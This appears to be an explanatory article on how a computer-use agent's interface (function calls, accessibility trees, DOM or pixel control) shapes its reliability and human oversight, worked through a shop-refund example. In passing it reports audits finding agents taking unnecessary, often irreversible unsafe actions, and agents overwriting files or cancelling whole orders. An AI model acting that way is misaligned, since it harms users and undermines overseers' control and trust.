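# How an agent's choice of interface to a computer affects reliability and oversight

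## The four interfaces and what they can change

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software on someone's behalf. It receives a task in ordinary language, then alternates between observing the computer and acting on it until it finishes or gives up. Typical tasks include scheduling, browsing and editing documents. The interface is the pair of channels through which the agent observes and acts.

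Agents commonly use four interfaces to a computer. An agent can send function calls, which are requests that name an operation and supply its arguments. It can read an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen, originally meant for blind people's screen readers. It can drive a web browser through the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's internal tree of everything in a page, including what is hidden. Or it can use pixel control, looking at screenshots and sending mouse coordinates and keystrokes. The choice affects how often the agent fails, how it fails, what a person finds in the log afterwards, and where an outsider can plant text that the agent will read.

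*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al.) classified 87 agents published between 2018 and 2024. Text was the most common input overall, and 35 of the agents used only text, but by 2024 screenshots had become more common. The strongest models have since gone partly back to text. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) reports that frontier agents prefer the command line wherever they have one and take few or no screenshots.

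### The loop

The computer's state includes every running process, file and database record. The agent sees only part of this state, called the observation. A screenshot, for example, shows the front window but not what is behind it. The model chooses an action based on the observation, the user's instruction and usually some memory of earlier steps. The action changes the state, and the cycle starts again.

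A model acts on a computer through a program called the harness, which gathers the observations, runs the actions and keeps the trace, a record of what the agent observed, what reasons it gave, what it did and what came back. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes how this works with screenshots. The harness sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions such as clicks and keystrokes. The harness runs them in order, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Because one reply can hold several actions, the model may click, type and click again without seeing the screen in between.

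Agents can also miss changes they didn't make. Sager and colleagues point out that most agents take a screenshot only after their own actions. A new email or a coworker's edit can make that screenshot outdated before the agent acts on it.

The loop also has to turn an intention into a concrete target. To carry out "click Refund", for example, the computer needs a particular element or point on the screen. This conversion is called grounding, and each interface does it differently.

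*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness, the environment and the user who delegates the task as separate parts of one system, because changing the available commands or the feedback the model receives can change the results even when the model stays the same. The interface is part of the harness, so a success rate measures the model and the interface together.

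### One refund, done four ways

In an invented example, an agent must refund $30 on order 1042 in the admin page of an online shop. The page has several similar tables of orders, and every row ends with a "Refund" button.

With a function call, the agent sends the shop's software a request such as `refund_order(order_id=1042, amount=30)` and gets back either a record of the refund or an error. It never opens the page, so the similar tables cannot confuse it, though it can still put the wrong number in the request.

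With an accessibility tree, the harness gives the model a text outline of the page in which each control has a role, a name and an element reference. For example, a button might be named "Refund" and have the reference e57. The model finds the row for order 1042, replies with an instruction to click e57, and fills in the amount the same way. If the outline lists a dozen buttons all named "Refund", the model has to work out from the surrounding text which one belongs to order 1042.

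Through the DOM, the agent writes a short browser script that finds the table row containing order number 1042 and clicks the button in that row. The script can use details that don't appear on screen, such as an internal order identifier. It can also match a hidden copy of the row by mistake.

With pixel control, the agent looks at a screenshot, finds the row and clicks at, say, 1180 pixels across and 412 down. It types 30, takes another screenshot and clicks the button that confirms the refund. If the first click lands slightly too low, it opens the refund for order 1043 instead.

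### What the agent reads and how it acts

These four names simplify slightly too much, since each one combines a way of observing with a way of acting, and real systems mix them. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, the agent reads a screenshot and an accessibility tree but acts by screen coordinates. It can learn from the tree that a button exists, what it does and where it is, but must still use the mouse to click it. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes an agent that observes a screenshot and the text output of its last command. It acts only through a command shell, which it uses for ordinary commands and for short scripts that move the mouse.

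Some tests vary only what the agent reads. *ProSoftArena* (2026) gives the agent a screenshot, an accessibility tree or a Set-of-Marks image, which is a screenshot with numbered labels drawn on the controls. The agent has the same 13 mouse and keyboard actions in each case.

The interface in a test may also differ from the one an agent would find at work. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) can supply a tree in which every control has a stable identifier, but it acknowledges that real health-record and insurance systems typically do not expose such identifiers. *OS-Omni* (2026) also supports trees, but its main experiments use only screenshots because trees are incomplete or missing in some applications.

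Separating the two channels helps identify what went wrong. If the agent refunds the wrong order, it may have misread the page and chosen the wrong row, or it may have chosen the right row but clicked the wrong one. A better observation fixes the first problem but may not help with the second. If an experiment changes both channels at once, researchers cannot tell which change made the difference.

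### What counts as reliable

Reliability covers how often the agent succeeds, whether it succeeds again on the same task, and what else it changes along the way.

The success rate is the share of attempts that leave the computer in the state the task requires. A program called a verifier usually determines this by inspecting the final state. For the refund, it would check the shop's database for one refund of $30 on order 1042.

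Measuring repeatability requires several runs of the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a strong agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on roughly two tasks in five it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The average pass rate can stay the same even when results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini working from pixels passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

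Part of the variation between runs comes from the screen. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists clocks, notifications, loading delays and keyboard focus among the things that differ between supposedly identical runs. Part comes from the model, but removing the randomness in how it picks words does not reliably help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried it, two of three models became more repeatable and one became less so. Results also vary when agents use function calls. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same tasks five times through function calls. Each model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

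Harmful side effects are changes that nobody asked for, such as a second refund. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder as instructed but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A verifier that checks only for a tidy folder would pass that run. Such side effects also occur in practice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 2,518 agent runs that found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and some were in runs that the benchmark had scored as solved.

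A success rate can include side effects. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does something like this, counting a set of repeated trials as successful only if every trial leaves the correct state and has no collateral effects. There is a good case for also reporting harm separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its combined reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent average.

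### What counts as oversight

Oversight starts with a legible trace, a record that lets a reader easily tell what the agent did, what it acted on, and what effect that had. A reader can understand "Refunded $30 on order 1042" on its own, but needs the screenshot to understand "Clicked at 1180, 412".

Oversight also includes control before the act, when a person or a rule can still stop the refund. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it confirms a financial transaction. After the act, someone can review the result and correct it if necessary. Zhu and Cai use "verifiable" only for cases where evidence outside the model's own account can settle whether it succeeded, followed the rules and avoided important side effects. By that standard, the shop's payment record is much stronger evidence of the refund than the agent's closing message that it has issued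 one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, every step has to go right, and each goes right with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of finishing without a mistake is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, its success rate falls by more than half, to about 36%.

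An interface can change p, by making each step easier or harder to get right, and n, because some interfaces need more steps for the same job. If the refund takes two function calls (one to look up the order, one to refund it), 99% success per step gives 98% overall. If it takes twelve clicks and keystrokes, the same 99% gives 89%. These step counts are invented, but real tasks can be far longer. Hu and colleagues report that the typical task in OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, takes more than 300 tool calls. At that length, 99% per step would give a success rate of about 5%.

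### Where the calculation goes wrong

The best agents do much better than 5% on OSWorld 2.0. Either they get considerably more than 99% of steps right, or some of their mistakes don't make the task fail, or both. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful null model rather than an established law. The independence assumption can fail in more than one direction.

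Errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues studied runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. In command-line terminal tasks, agents got 5.3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. Clustering also leaves more runs free of errors. If those two rates held throughout, about 11% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. A run that starts well would have about a 34% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, compared with 9% if errors were independent and occurred at that 11% rate.

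Agents can also do better on long tasks than their results on single subtasks predict. Wan and colleagues built chains of up to 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the subtasks when they were given separately, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Some of this gap comes from the grader, which checks only the end of the chain and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Successful runs needed a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. The rest of the gap may reflect real competence, since a model that handles the start of a workflow tends to handle the later steps too.

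An interface can also affect whether an agent repairs its mistakes. Suppose the agent opens the refund for order 1043 by mistake. If the confirmation box names the order and the agent cancels, it has lost only a step or two. If it confirms, the money goes to the wrong customer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, a run has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, that rises to about 60%. The parameters are illustrative, but they show that repair can make a large difference even when the rate of new mistakes stays the same.

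Current agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes. Hu and colleagues put six agents back into the middle of their own failed runs without telling them that anything was wrong. The highest rate at which any agent recognised the problem was 44.0%, and the highest task completion rate, counting success in any of three tries, was 25.5%. The errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident, and the harness kept only the last 20 screenshots, so the original mistake could drop out of the agent's view before its effects showed. This is a hard test because it starts from failed runs, which excludes mistakes that agents fixed the first time. But Bang and colleagues also found that desktop agents seldom return to an earlier good state on their own. Recovery succeeded more than ten times as often when a dedicated recovery policy told the agent which state to restore, so agents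 seem to have much of the ability to recover but not use it.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on the feedback it gets from the computer. After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' data still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. They attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes a coding error that the agent's own reasoning missed, while the terminal tasks had no check as good. The terminal agents worked entirely in text, so a text interface does not guarantee useful feedback. For the refund, the agent needs a reply that includes the order and the amount, either in a returned record or in a confirmation box on the screen.

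## Function calls: APIs, command lines and declared tools

Function calls are well suited to returning such a record, because the programmers who write a function decide what it returns. They also decide in advance what the agent can request. The agent does not use the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus made for people.

### One call from start to finish

A call depends on a definition, which has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments that the function accepts and the type of each one. For the refund on order 1042, the shop's software might publish this definition:

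```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund a paid order, in full or in part.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
        "description": "US dollars"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
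}
```

This schema requires a whole number for the order and an amount above zero, and it allows no other arguments. The harness gives the model the definition along with the user's request, and the model writes a call:

```json
{ "name": "refund_order", "arguments": { "order_id": 1042, "amount": 30 } }
```

So far the model has only produced text, and no money has moved. The surrounding application still has to parse the arguments, check whether the call is valid and run the code, according to Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*.

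A function call can be validated at three points. The first is while the model is writing it. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the model's arguments match the schema, provided the schema uses only features the setting supports. Such systems usually work by blocking any next piece of text that would break the schema. The harness can then check the finished call. Finally, the program that receives the call can check it against its own data, and only this last check can show that order 1042 does not exist or that the customer has already been refunded.

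If the call passes, the program runs and returns a result:

```json
{ "refund_id": "R-889", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 30, "status": "completed" }
```

Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called servers describe the functions they offer to agents. Its specification for these functions, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requires servers to validate every input. If a server publishes a schema for its output, its results must fit that schema.

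The specification distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. A protocol error is a fault in the request itself, such as naming a tool that does not exist. An execution error occurs when the request is well formed but the tool cannot carry it out, perhaps because a date is in the past or a refund is larger than the payment. The harness should pass execution errors to the model, which can use a message such as "only $25 of this order remains refundable" to correct its request. The harness may also pass on protocol errors, but models are less likely to be able to fix them.

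A server can also respond by requesting more information it needs to finish the call. The harness collects that information, from the user if necessary, and resends the call with it included.

### APIs, commands, tools and code

Suppose the shop now wants to refund $30 on every order that a storm delayed last week. The agent could do this through several kinds of function call.

A web API is a set of addresses to which programs send requests over the internet. The shop's API might accept refund requests at `/orders/1042/refunds`. Companies built most web APIs for ordinary software, so an agent that can send web requests can use a service that has no features designed for AI. The agent needs documentation to know what to send, and usually a key to prove it has permission. For the storm refunds, it would request the list of delayed orders and then send one refund request for each.

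On a command line, the agent types commands that run programs. It can use local files and installed software, which a remote API cannot reach, and it can print a command's help text to learn how to use it. It can also feed the output of one command into another, so a list of 400 delayed orders doesn't have to pass through the model, which might drop or garble a line. Developers often add skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that the agent opens when a task calls for them. A skill can hold a procedure that would not fit in a schema, such as checking for an earlier refund before issuing a new one.

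MCP puts every function into the same format. A harness requests the list of tools from a server and can call any of them without custom code for that service. The list can depend on the login, so a trainee's agent might see a tool for looking up orders but none for refunding them. Because each call arrives as a name with separate arguments, the harness can easily block or check one operation. Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and the harness then needs a prefix to tell them apart.

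The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no session that links one call to the next. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must repeat in later calls. This adds a small chance of error, because the model can add an item to the wrong basket or to one that has expired. MCP recommends that servers state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts and, if it has expired, return an error that lets the model create a new one.

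With free-form code, the agent writes a whole program and the harness runs it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes custom tools that accept free text instead of arguments that fit a schema, and that text can be a program. One script could find the delayed orders, skip those already refunded, add up the cost and issue the remaining refunds, even if nobody had foreseen the task. But a schema cannot usefully check a program. Its limits are the permissions of the account that runs it and the sandbox, if there is one.

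These kinds overlap. Many MCP servers pass requests on to a web API. MCP's specification includes an example tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query, both as plain text. The tool is declared in the standard format, but it lets the agent run free-form code, so a call that satisfies the schema could read one order or delete all of them.

### WebMCP: tools inside a web page

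An MCP server for a website usually runs separately from the pages people see, and often needs its own login. WebMCP, a proposal led by engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts the functions in the page instead. It describes tools the way MCP does but does not use the protocol itself.

When the shop's admin page loads, its own JavaScript would register the refund function with the browser:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
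  name: "refund_order",
  description: "Refund a paid order, in full or in part.",
  inputSchema: refundSchema,
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ order_id, amount }) => issueRefund(order_id, amount)
});
```

Here `refundSchema` stands for the schema shown earlier, and `issueRefund` for the code the page's Refund button already runs. Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, the browser rejects a tool with an empty description or a name the page has already used. `consequentialHint` marks the action as significant or hard to reverse, so the browser or agent can ask the user first. The hint is off unless the page's author turns it on.

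The browser relays tool calls between the page and the agent, which may be part of the browser, an extension or a chat window on the page. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), part of Chrome's documentation, describes the exchange. The agent requests the list of tools and receives each one's name, description, schema and site of origin. When the agent calls a tool, the browser runs the tool's `execute` function inside the page and returns the result. If the call sends the browser to a new page, the agent gets an empty value instead. If a refund call ended on a confirmation page, for example, the agent would have to read that page to learn what had happened.

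Because the function runs inside the page, it has the same access as the rest of the page's code. If a clerk has signed in, the refund goes out under the clerk's login and the shop's server applies the clerk's permissions, so the shop does not have to build a second login for agents. However, Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) notes that WebMCP does not prevent an agent from using the site's other controls. Leaving out a tool for deleting customers therefore does not stop an agent from clicking "Delete customer".

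Each page must register its own WebMCP tools, and it can add or remove them as its display changes. An MCP server's tool list, by contrast, must not change as a side effect of other calls on the same connection. With WebMCP, `refund_order` might exist only while an order is open, so the agent has to check the list again as it moves between pages and views. It also has to visit a site to find out whether the site has any tools, a limitation that Chrome for Developers (2026) acknowledges.

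By default, frames from other sites, such as an embedded payment form, cannot register tools. The page must give the frame permission, and the frame must name the outside sites that may use its tools.

Site owners can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding a few attributes. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking form, whose date, time, name and email fields become the arguments. Developers have so far preferred JavaScript. According to Dominic Farolino of Google, pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times by August 2026, far more often than forms. Farolino says this is because many tasks, such as filtering the items on a page or adding a layer in a picture editor, do not fit a form.

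WebMCP was still experimental in late 2026. Chrome began an origin trial in version 149, allowing sites that sign up to use the unfinished feature with real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) gives version 156 as the trial's planned end. On 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed trials in both Chrome and Edge, and listed ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting the feature. According to Microsoft's documentation of 2 December, developers can test WebMCP in Edge 159 or later, through a setting on their own machines or an origin trial for live sites.

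The draft is not a web standard, and its details keep changing. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports that the editors removed several functions in the spring and then moved the whole interface from one browser object to another. Changes like these can break a site that adopted an earlier version. Other browser makers have not committed to the draft. The team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, has opposed the design, and Mozilla was still working out its position in October.

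The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has also asked its Technical Architecture Group (TAG) to review the proposal. In an October comment, part of the W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the group accepted that agents can be slow and brittle on ordinary pages and that WebMCP addresses this, but it had not reached a verdict. Its concerns include that a page could offer agents functions that people and screen readers cannot reach, and that users might not know which tools exist without asking the agent.

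Chrome for Developers, by contrast, presents visibility as an advantage, because tools run on the open page where the user can watch. But what the user sees depends on how the page's author writes each tool. A refund tool can update the table of orders on the screen, or it can change only the shop's database, which leaves the clerk looking at old information.

### What the agent no longer has to do

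A function call removes most of the grounding work, and the agent does not have to learn how to use a particular date picker. It still has to determine that "Maria's order from Tuesday" is order number 1042, so part of the difficulty moves from operating the screen to choosing the arguments.

Redesigns also disrupt function calls less. If the shop moves the Refund button into a menu, an agent that clicks at a remembered position will miss it, while `refund_order` works as before. Functions also change, but other programs depend on them, so companies tend to announce changes and keep old versions running for a while.

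Function calls make timing simpler. An agent working on the screen has to judge whether a page has finished loading, and may miss a button that moves just before the click. A function normally returns when it has finished, though some slow operations return immediately with a note that the job has started, and the agent has to check back later.

Calls also take fewer steps, and WebMCP's supporters report large savings in time and cost over operating the page.

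If the shop issues the refund but the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the refund went through. If it tries again, the customer may receive $60. Many payment APIs solve this by letting the caller attach a unique key to each request. If the same key arrives twice, the server returns the first result and does not pay again. This works only if the agent or the harness reuses the key when retrying, and a model that writes a new request may create a new key.

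### How function calls fail

The function an agent needs may not exist. For example, the admin page may have a checkbox for waiving the return fee, but no available function includes that option. A cautious agent would report this or switch to the page, while a less cautious one might use the nearest available function and cancel the whole order. Microsoft advises sites to keep their normal controls available, which serves people without agents and gives agents another way to do the task.

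Sometimes a function behaves differently from its description. The model chooses a function and fills in its arguments from the published definition, usually without seeing the code. If the definition of a refund function gives the amount in dollars but the code reads it as cents, a call with `amount: 30` refunds 30 cents instead of $30. A clerk using the admin page would probably see "$0.30" before confirming. The agent may find out only from the result, and only if the amount appears there in a form that reveals the mistake.

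Descriptions can also contain rules that nothing enforces. Marcos Cáceres, a member of the TAG, criticised a WebMCP example for putting limits such as a minimum and maximum in its instructions to the model instead of in the HTML. If the shop writes "never refund more than $100" in the description of `refund_order`, the rule works only as long as the model follows it. Adding `"maximum": 100` to the schema and checking calls against it would block a $500 refund every time. The TAG also said in its interim comment that success with WebMCP still depends on the model, the schema and the wording of the descriptions.

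A missing argument can cause trouble because forms often supply default values that functions do not. The shop's refund form might open with "Return item to stock" and "Email the customer" already ticked, so a clerk who submits it does both without having to think about them. The function in the example has no arguments for either. Unless its programmers built these steps in, an agent that calls it will issue the correct refund but leave the stock count wrong and the customer uninformed.

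Conversely, a function can supply a default that the agent has not been told about. Klepper and Beaufort's example tool for a pizza-making page can add, remove or toggle a layer of sauce or cheese. The schema requires the layer but not the action. If the agent leaves out the action, the tool reports that it toggled the layer, a default that neither the description nor the schema mentions. An agent trying to add cheese to a pizza that already has some could remove it instead. The reply would not reveal the mistake, because it gives the action and the layer but not whether the cheese is now on or off.

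Validation cannot catch a value that is allowed but wrong. A refund for order 1043 passes every check in the schema even if the customer meant 1042. Strict settings may also hide some mistakes. If the user never gave an amount, a model that has to fill in `amount` may invent one, whereas an incomplete call would have failed visibly. Programmers can lower the risk by requiring a second detail that identifies the same order. If `refund_order` also required the customer's surname, the shop's server could reject a call where the surname did not match the order number.

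The most damaging mistakes come from single calls that change many records. With a tool like `execute_sql`, the agent might set a refund for one order like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund_due = 30 WHERE order_id = 1042;
```

Without its `WHERE` clause, the same command is still valid, but it sets a $30 refund on every order the shop has ever taken. Making the same mistake on the admin page would take thousands of clicks, giving someone time to notice.

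The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to limit how often an agent can call their tools, but that does not help when a single call does all the damage. A cap on how many records a call may change would limit the damage. A trial run that returns the number of affected records before anything changes would also help, since an agent that expected 1 and got back 48,210 would have a reason to stop.

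## Accessibility trees and the DOM

When no suitable function exists, an agent has to use the controls made for people. It can often do so by reading the accessibility tree or the DOM instead of a screenshot. An accessibility tree can describe almost any kind of application. The DOM exists only for web pages but holds far more detail about them.

### Where an accessibility tree comes from

A screen reader needs data showing that part of the screen is a button, that its name is "Refund" and that the user can press it. It requests this data from the application through the operating system, rather than inferring it from the image on the screen. An agent's harness can make the same requests.

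Windows offers this service through UI Automation, macOS through its Accessibility API, Linux through AT-SPI (Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface) and Android through its accessibility framework. They use different names for roles and commands, so a harness needs separate code for each.

Applications that use the system's standard buttons and menus get most of their accessibility tree automatically, because these controls already expose their role and visible text. Programmers who draw their own controls have to write the descriptions themselves. Some programs, including Chrome, build the full tree only when they detect a screen reader or similar software, so a harness may have to switch it on first.

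For a web page, the browser builds the tree from the DOM. According to *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026), the tree is accurate if the page uses HTML elements that state their purpose and correct ARIA attributes, which are labels that developers add for screen readers. The shop's programmers could write the Refund button in either of these ways:

```html
<button>Refund</button>
<div class="btn" onclick="openRefund(1042)">Refund</div>
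```

With the right styling, the two lines look identical on screen. In the accessibility tree, the first becomes a button named "Refund" but the second becomes text, so an agent may have no sign that it can click there. Adding `role="button"` to the second line would make it a button in the tree too.

### What a node holds

Each element in the tree is a node, which usually has a role (such as button or checkbox), a name, a state (such as disabled or ticked), a position on the screen and a list of supported actions. The node's place in the tree shows what contains it, such as the table that a row belongs to.

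*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes an accessibility-tree node from a Linux desktop for the upvote arrow on a discussion site. The node has the role push-button and the name "Upvote". It is enabled and visible, measures 15 by 15 pixels, and supports two actions: pressing it and opening its context menu. The node also records that its name came from a tooltip. The arrow shows no text, so without the tooltip the node might have had no name.

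Harnesses usually convert nodes into a shorter format before the model reads them. In the format used by Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation library, part of the shop's admin page might look like this:

```
- table "Orders" [ref=e40]:
  - row "1042 Maria Lopez $80.00 Refund" [ref=e52]:
    - cell "1042" [ref=e53]
    - cell "Maria Lopez" [ref=e54]
    - cell "$80.00" [ref=e55]
    - cell "Refund" [ref=e56]:
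      - button "Refund" [ref=e57]
  - row "1043 Jonas Weber $45.00 Refund" [ref=e58]:
    - cell "1043" [ref=e59]
    - cell "Jonas Weber" [ref=e60]
    - cell "$45.00" [ref=e61]
    - cell "Refund" [ref=e62]:
      - button "Refund" [ref=e63]
```

The indentation shows that e57 belongs to order 1042 and e63 to order 1043. To open the refund, the model replies with `browser_click { target: "e57" }`.

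### Pruning and numbering

The full tree is often too long to give to a model at every step. In the Linux capture with the upvote arrow, only 448 of the tree's 2,730 nodes belonged to the web page. The rest described the desktop and the browser's own toolbars and menus.

The simplest remedy is to cut the text at a fixed length. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei et al., 2024), an early test of agents on data-science software, limited the tree to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A cut like this can remove the row the agent needs, and the remaining text may not show that the row is missing.

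A harness can also filter the nodes, keeping the ones that are visible, enabled or likely to matter for the task, but this can remove context the agent needs. If a harness keeps only what the agent can click, the fragment above shrinks to two buttons named "Refund" with nothing to tell them apart.

Another option is to let the agent request only part of the tree. Playwright's *Snapshots*, which documents a server that lets agents control a browser, describes how an agent can request one branch, limit the tree's depth or search it. A search for "1042" would return the matching nodes with a few lines around them and the path from the top of the page. The agent has to know what to search for, so it could miss a banner saying that refunds are suspended today.

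Harnesses number the nodes in a separate step. Playwright gives every node in the tree a reference, including headings and cells, while other harnesses number only the controls. Some then draw the same numbers on a screenshot to make a Set-of-Marks image. Cao and colleagues did this, so any control missing from their tree was also missing from the marks, even if it was visible in the screenshot.

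### How an action on a node works

The harness keeps a table that links each reference to a node. When the model issues a click on e57, the harness looks up the node and acts on it in one of two ways.

An agent can ask the application to perform an accessibility node's own action. On macOS, for example, a button may offer an action called AXPress. In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) prefer this action to a simulated click because it does not depend on the button's position, so the window can move between the observation and the action without causing a miss.

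Alternatively, the harness can calculate the element's center and send a mouse click there. For the upvote arrow, whose corner is at (468, 243), that would be about (475, 250). This works for controls that offer no action of their own. But if a notification has just appeared over that spot, the click lands on the notification.

Either way, the model never has to estimate a coordinate, though it can still choose the wrong reference.

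### Driving a page through the DOM

Programs usually control Chrome and related browsers through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which was designed for debugging tools. Over CDP, a program can request the page's DOM, run JavaScript in the page, send mouse and keyboard input, and receive notifications of events such as a download starting or a tab crashing.

Few programmers write these commands by hand. A library such as Playwright wraps them in shorter ones and also works with Firefox and Safari's engine. This line opens the refund for order 1042:

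```js
await page.getByRole('row', { name: '1042' })
          .getByRole('button', { name: 'Refund' }).click();
```

The expressions in brackets are selectors, which describe an element instead of pointing to it. This one uses roles and names, so it depends on the same labels as an accessibility tree. Other selectors use an element's identifier (`#refund-1042`), its visible text, or its position, such as the button in the third row. Selectors based on position are the most fragile, because a new order at the top of the table moves every existing row down by one.

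Selectors can also match too much. Playwright looks for "1042" anywhere in the row's name by default, so the line above also matches order 21042. If both orders are on the page, Playwright finds two buttons and returns an error. If order 1042 is on the next page of results, Playwright finds only the button for 21042 and clicks it.

Playwright's documentation advises agents to use references from the latest snapshot, which point to the exact elements the agent just read about. Selectors are useful when the agent has already identified an element and can act on it without rereading the page.

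Before an agent can choose an element, the harness usually has to reduce the DOM to a list of things the agent can operate. Links, buttons and form fields are easy to recognise from their HTML tags, but plain elements that respond to clicks are harder to identify. The browser's snapshot can flag elements to which a script has attached a click listener, according to the documentation for Zendriver, another automation library. But many pages attach a single listener to a whole table and use a script to identify which row the user clicked. The snapshot then flags the table rather than its rows, so the harness needs other clues, such as a style that turns the mouse pointer into a hand.

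### Scripted events and real mouse input

One way for an agent that controls the DOM to click a button is to run a script in the page that calls the button's `click()` function. This triggers the button without any mouse movement or press, and works even when the button is off screen or behind something else.

Using a script to act on the page is convenient, but it lets the agent do things a person could not. If a warning covers the Refund button, a clerk has to respond to the warning before clicking the button, but a script can click it anyway. Browsers mark scripted events as untrusted, so a page can ignore them. Browsers also block some actions, such as opening a file chooser, unless the user has recently interacted with the page.

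Scripts can also change what a form shows without changing the data the page submits. Suppose the amount box starts at the full $80 and a script changes its value to 30. The box now shows 30, but if the page's code updates its own copy of the amount only when someone types, that copy is still 80. When the agent confirms the refund, Maria receives $80 instead of $30.

The other method is to send mouse and keyboard input through CDP. The browser treats this input much like input from a real mouse and keyboard, so a click goes to whatever element is on top at the click's coordinates. Playwright's ordinary click works this way. Before clicking, it scrolls to the element and waits until it is visible, enabled, still and uncovered.

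Simulated clicks do not reproduce everything a person can do. Whitford's *Browser Use vs Claude Computer Use* describes a script whose simulated clicks could not reliably open the month and year menus of a date picker in a browser running without a window. The solution was to set both menus through the DOM, although this is less like what a person does.

### One step of Browser Use

Browser Use is an open-source browser agent that combines the DOM with the accessibility tree. It originally ran on Playwright, but Browser Use's *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025) reports that it moved entirely to direct CDP commands in August 2025. Sweeting explains in *Closer to the Metal* that Playwright's Python version passes every command through a second program, which added delay when the agent checked thousands of element positions. The second program could also lose track of the browser's state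 and sometimes hung when a tab crashed.

Here is how one step would go in the refund example, using the published source code and default settings.

First, Browser Use waits briefly for the page to settle. Its *All Parameters* page lists settings for a minimum wait of a quarter of a second and a further half-second wait for network activity to stop. A slow table of orders could still be loading after that.

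The Browser Use code then requests several descriptions of the page at once: the DOM, the accessibility tree of each frame, and a snapshot of every element's position, style and place in the stacking order. The browser gives each element an internal number, which the code uses to match the descriptions. The Refund button now has one record, with its HTML tag from the DOM, its role and name from the accessibility tree, and its position from the snapshot.

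Next, it removes elements that a person could not see because they are hidden by their style, fully transparent, zero-sized or outside the visible part of their frame. Another filter, described in the documentation as slightly experimental, removes elements hidden behind others.

Browser Use puts the remaining controls in a numbered list, where the button might appear as `[14]<button>Refund</button>`. It keeps attributes that help the model understand a control, such as its placeholder text and whether it is ticked or expanded, and leaves out most others. If the shop stores the order number only in a custom attribute such as `data-order-id`, the model won't see it unless a developer adds that attribute to the ones Browser Use keeps.

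The model receives the list and, by default, gets a screenshot only if it requests one. It replies with an action, such as clicking element 14. Browser Use keeps a map from numbers to elements, which it uses to find element 14 and send the click over CDP. Each element's record includes its frame, its position and some fallback selectors. According to Sweeting, this lets the agent find the element again after the page is rearranged.

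One reply can contain up to four actions, and Browser Use runs them in order until the page changes. Clicking Refund opens a confirmation box, so the agent observes the page again before it continues. Its next reply could include two actions, typing 30 and clicking "Confirm refund". If typing the amount does not count as a change to the page, the refund goes through before the model has checked what the amount box shows.

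Browser Use previously updated its view of the page only between actions. Since it moved to CDP, separate monitors listen for events such as downloads and crashes as they occur.

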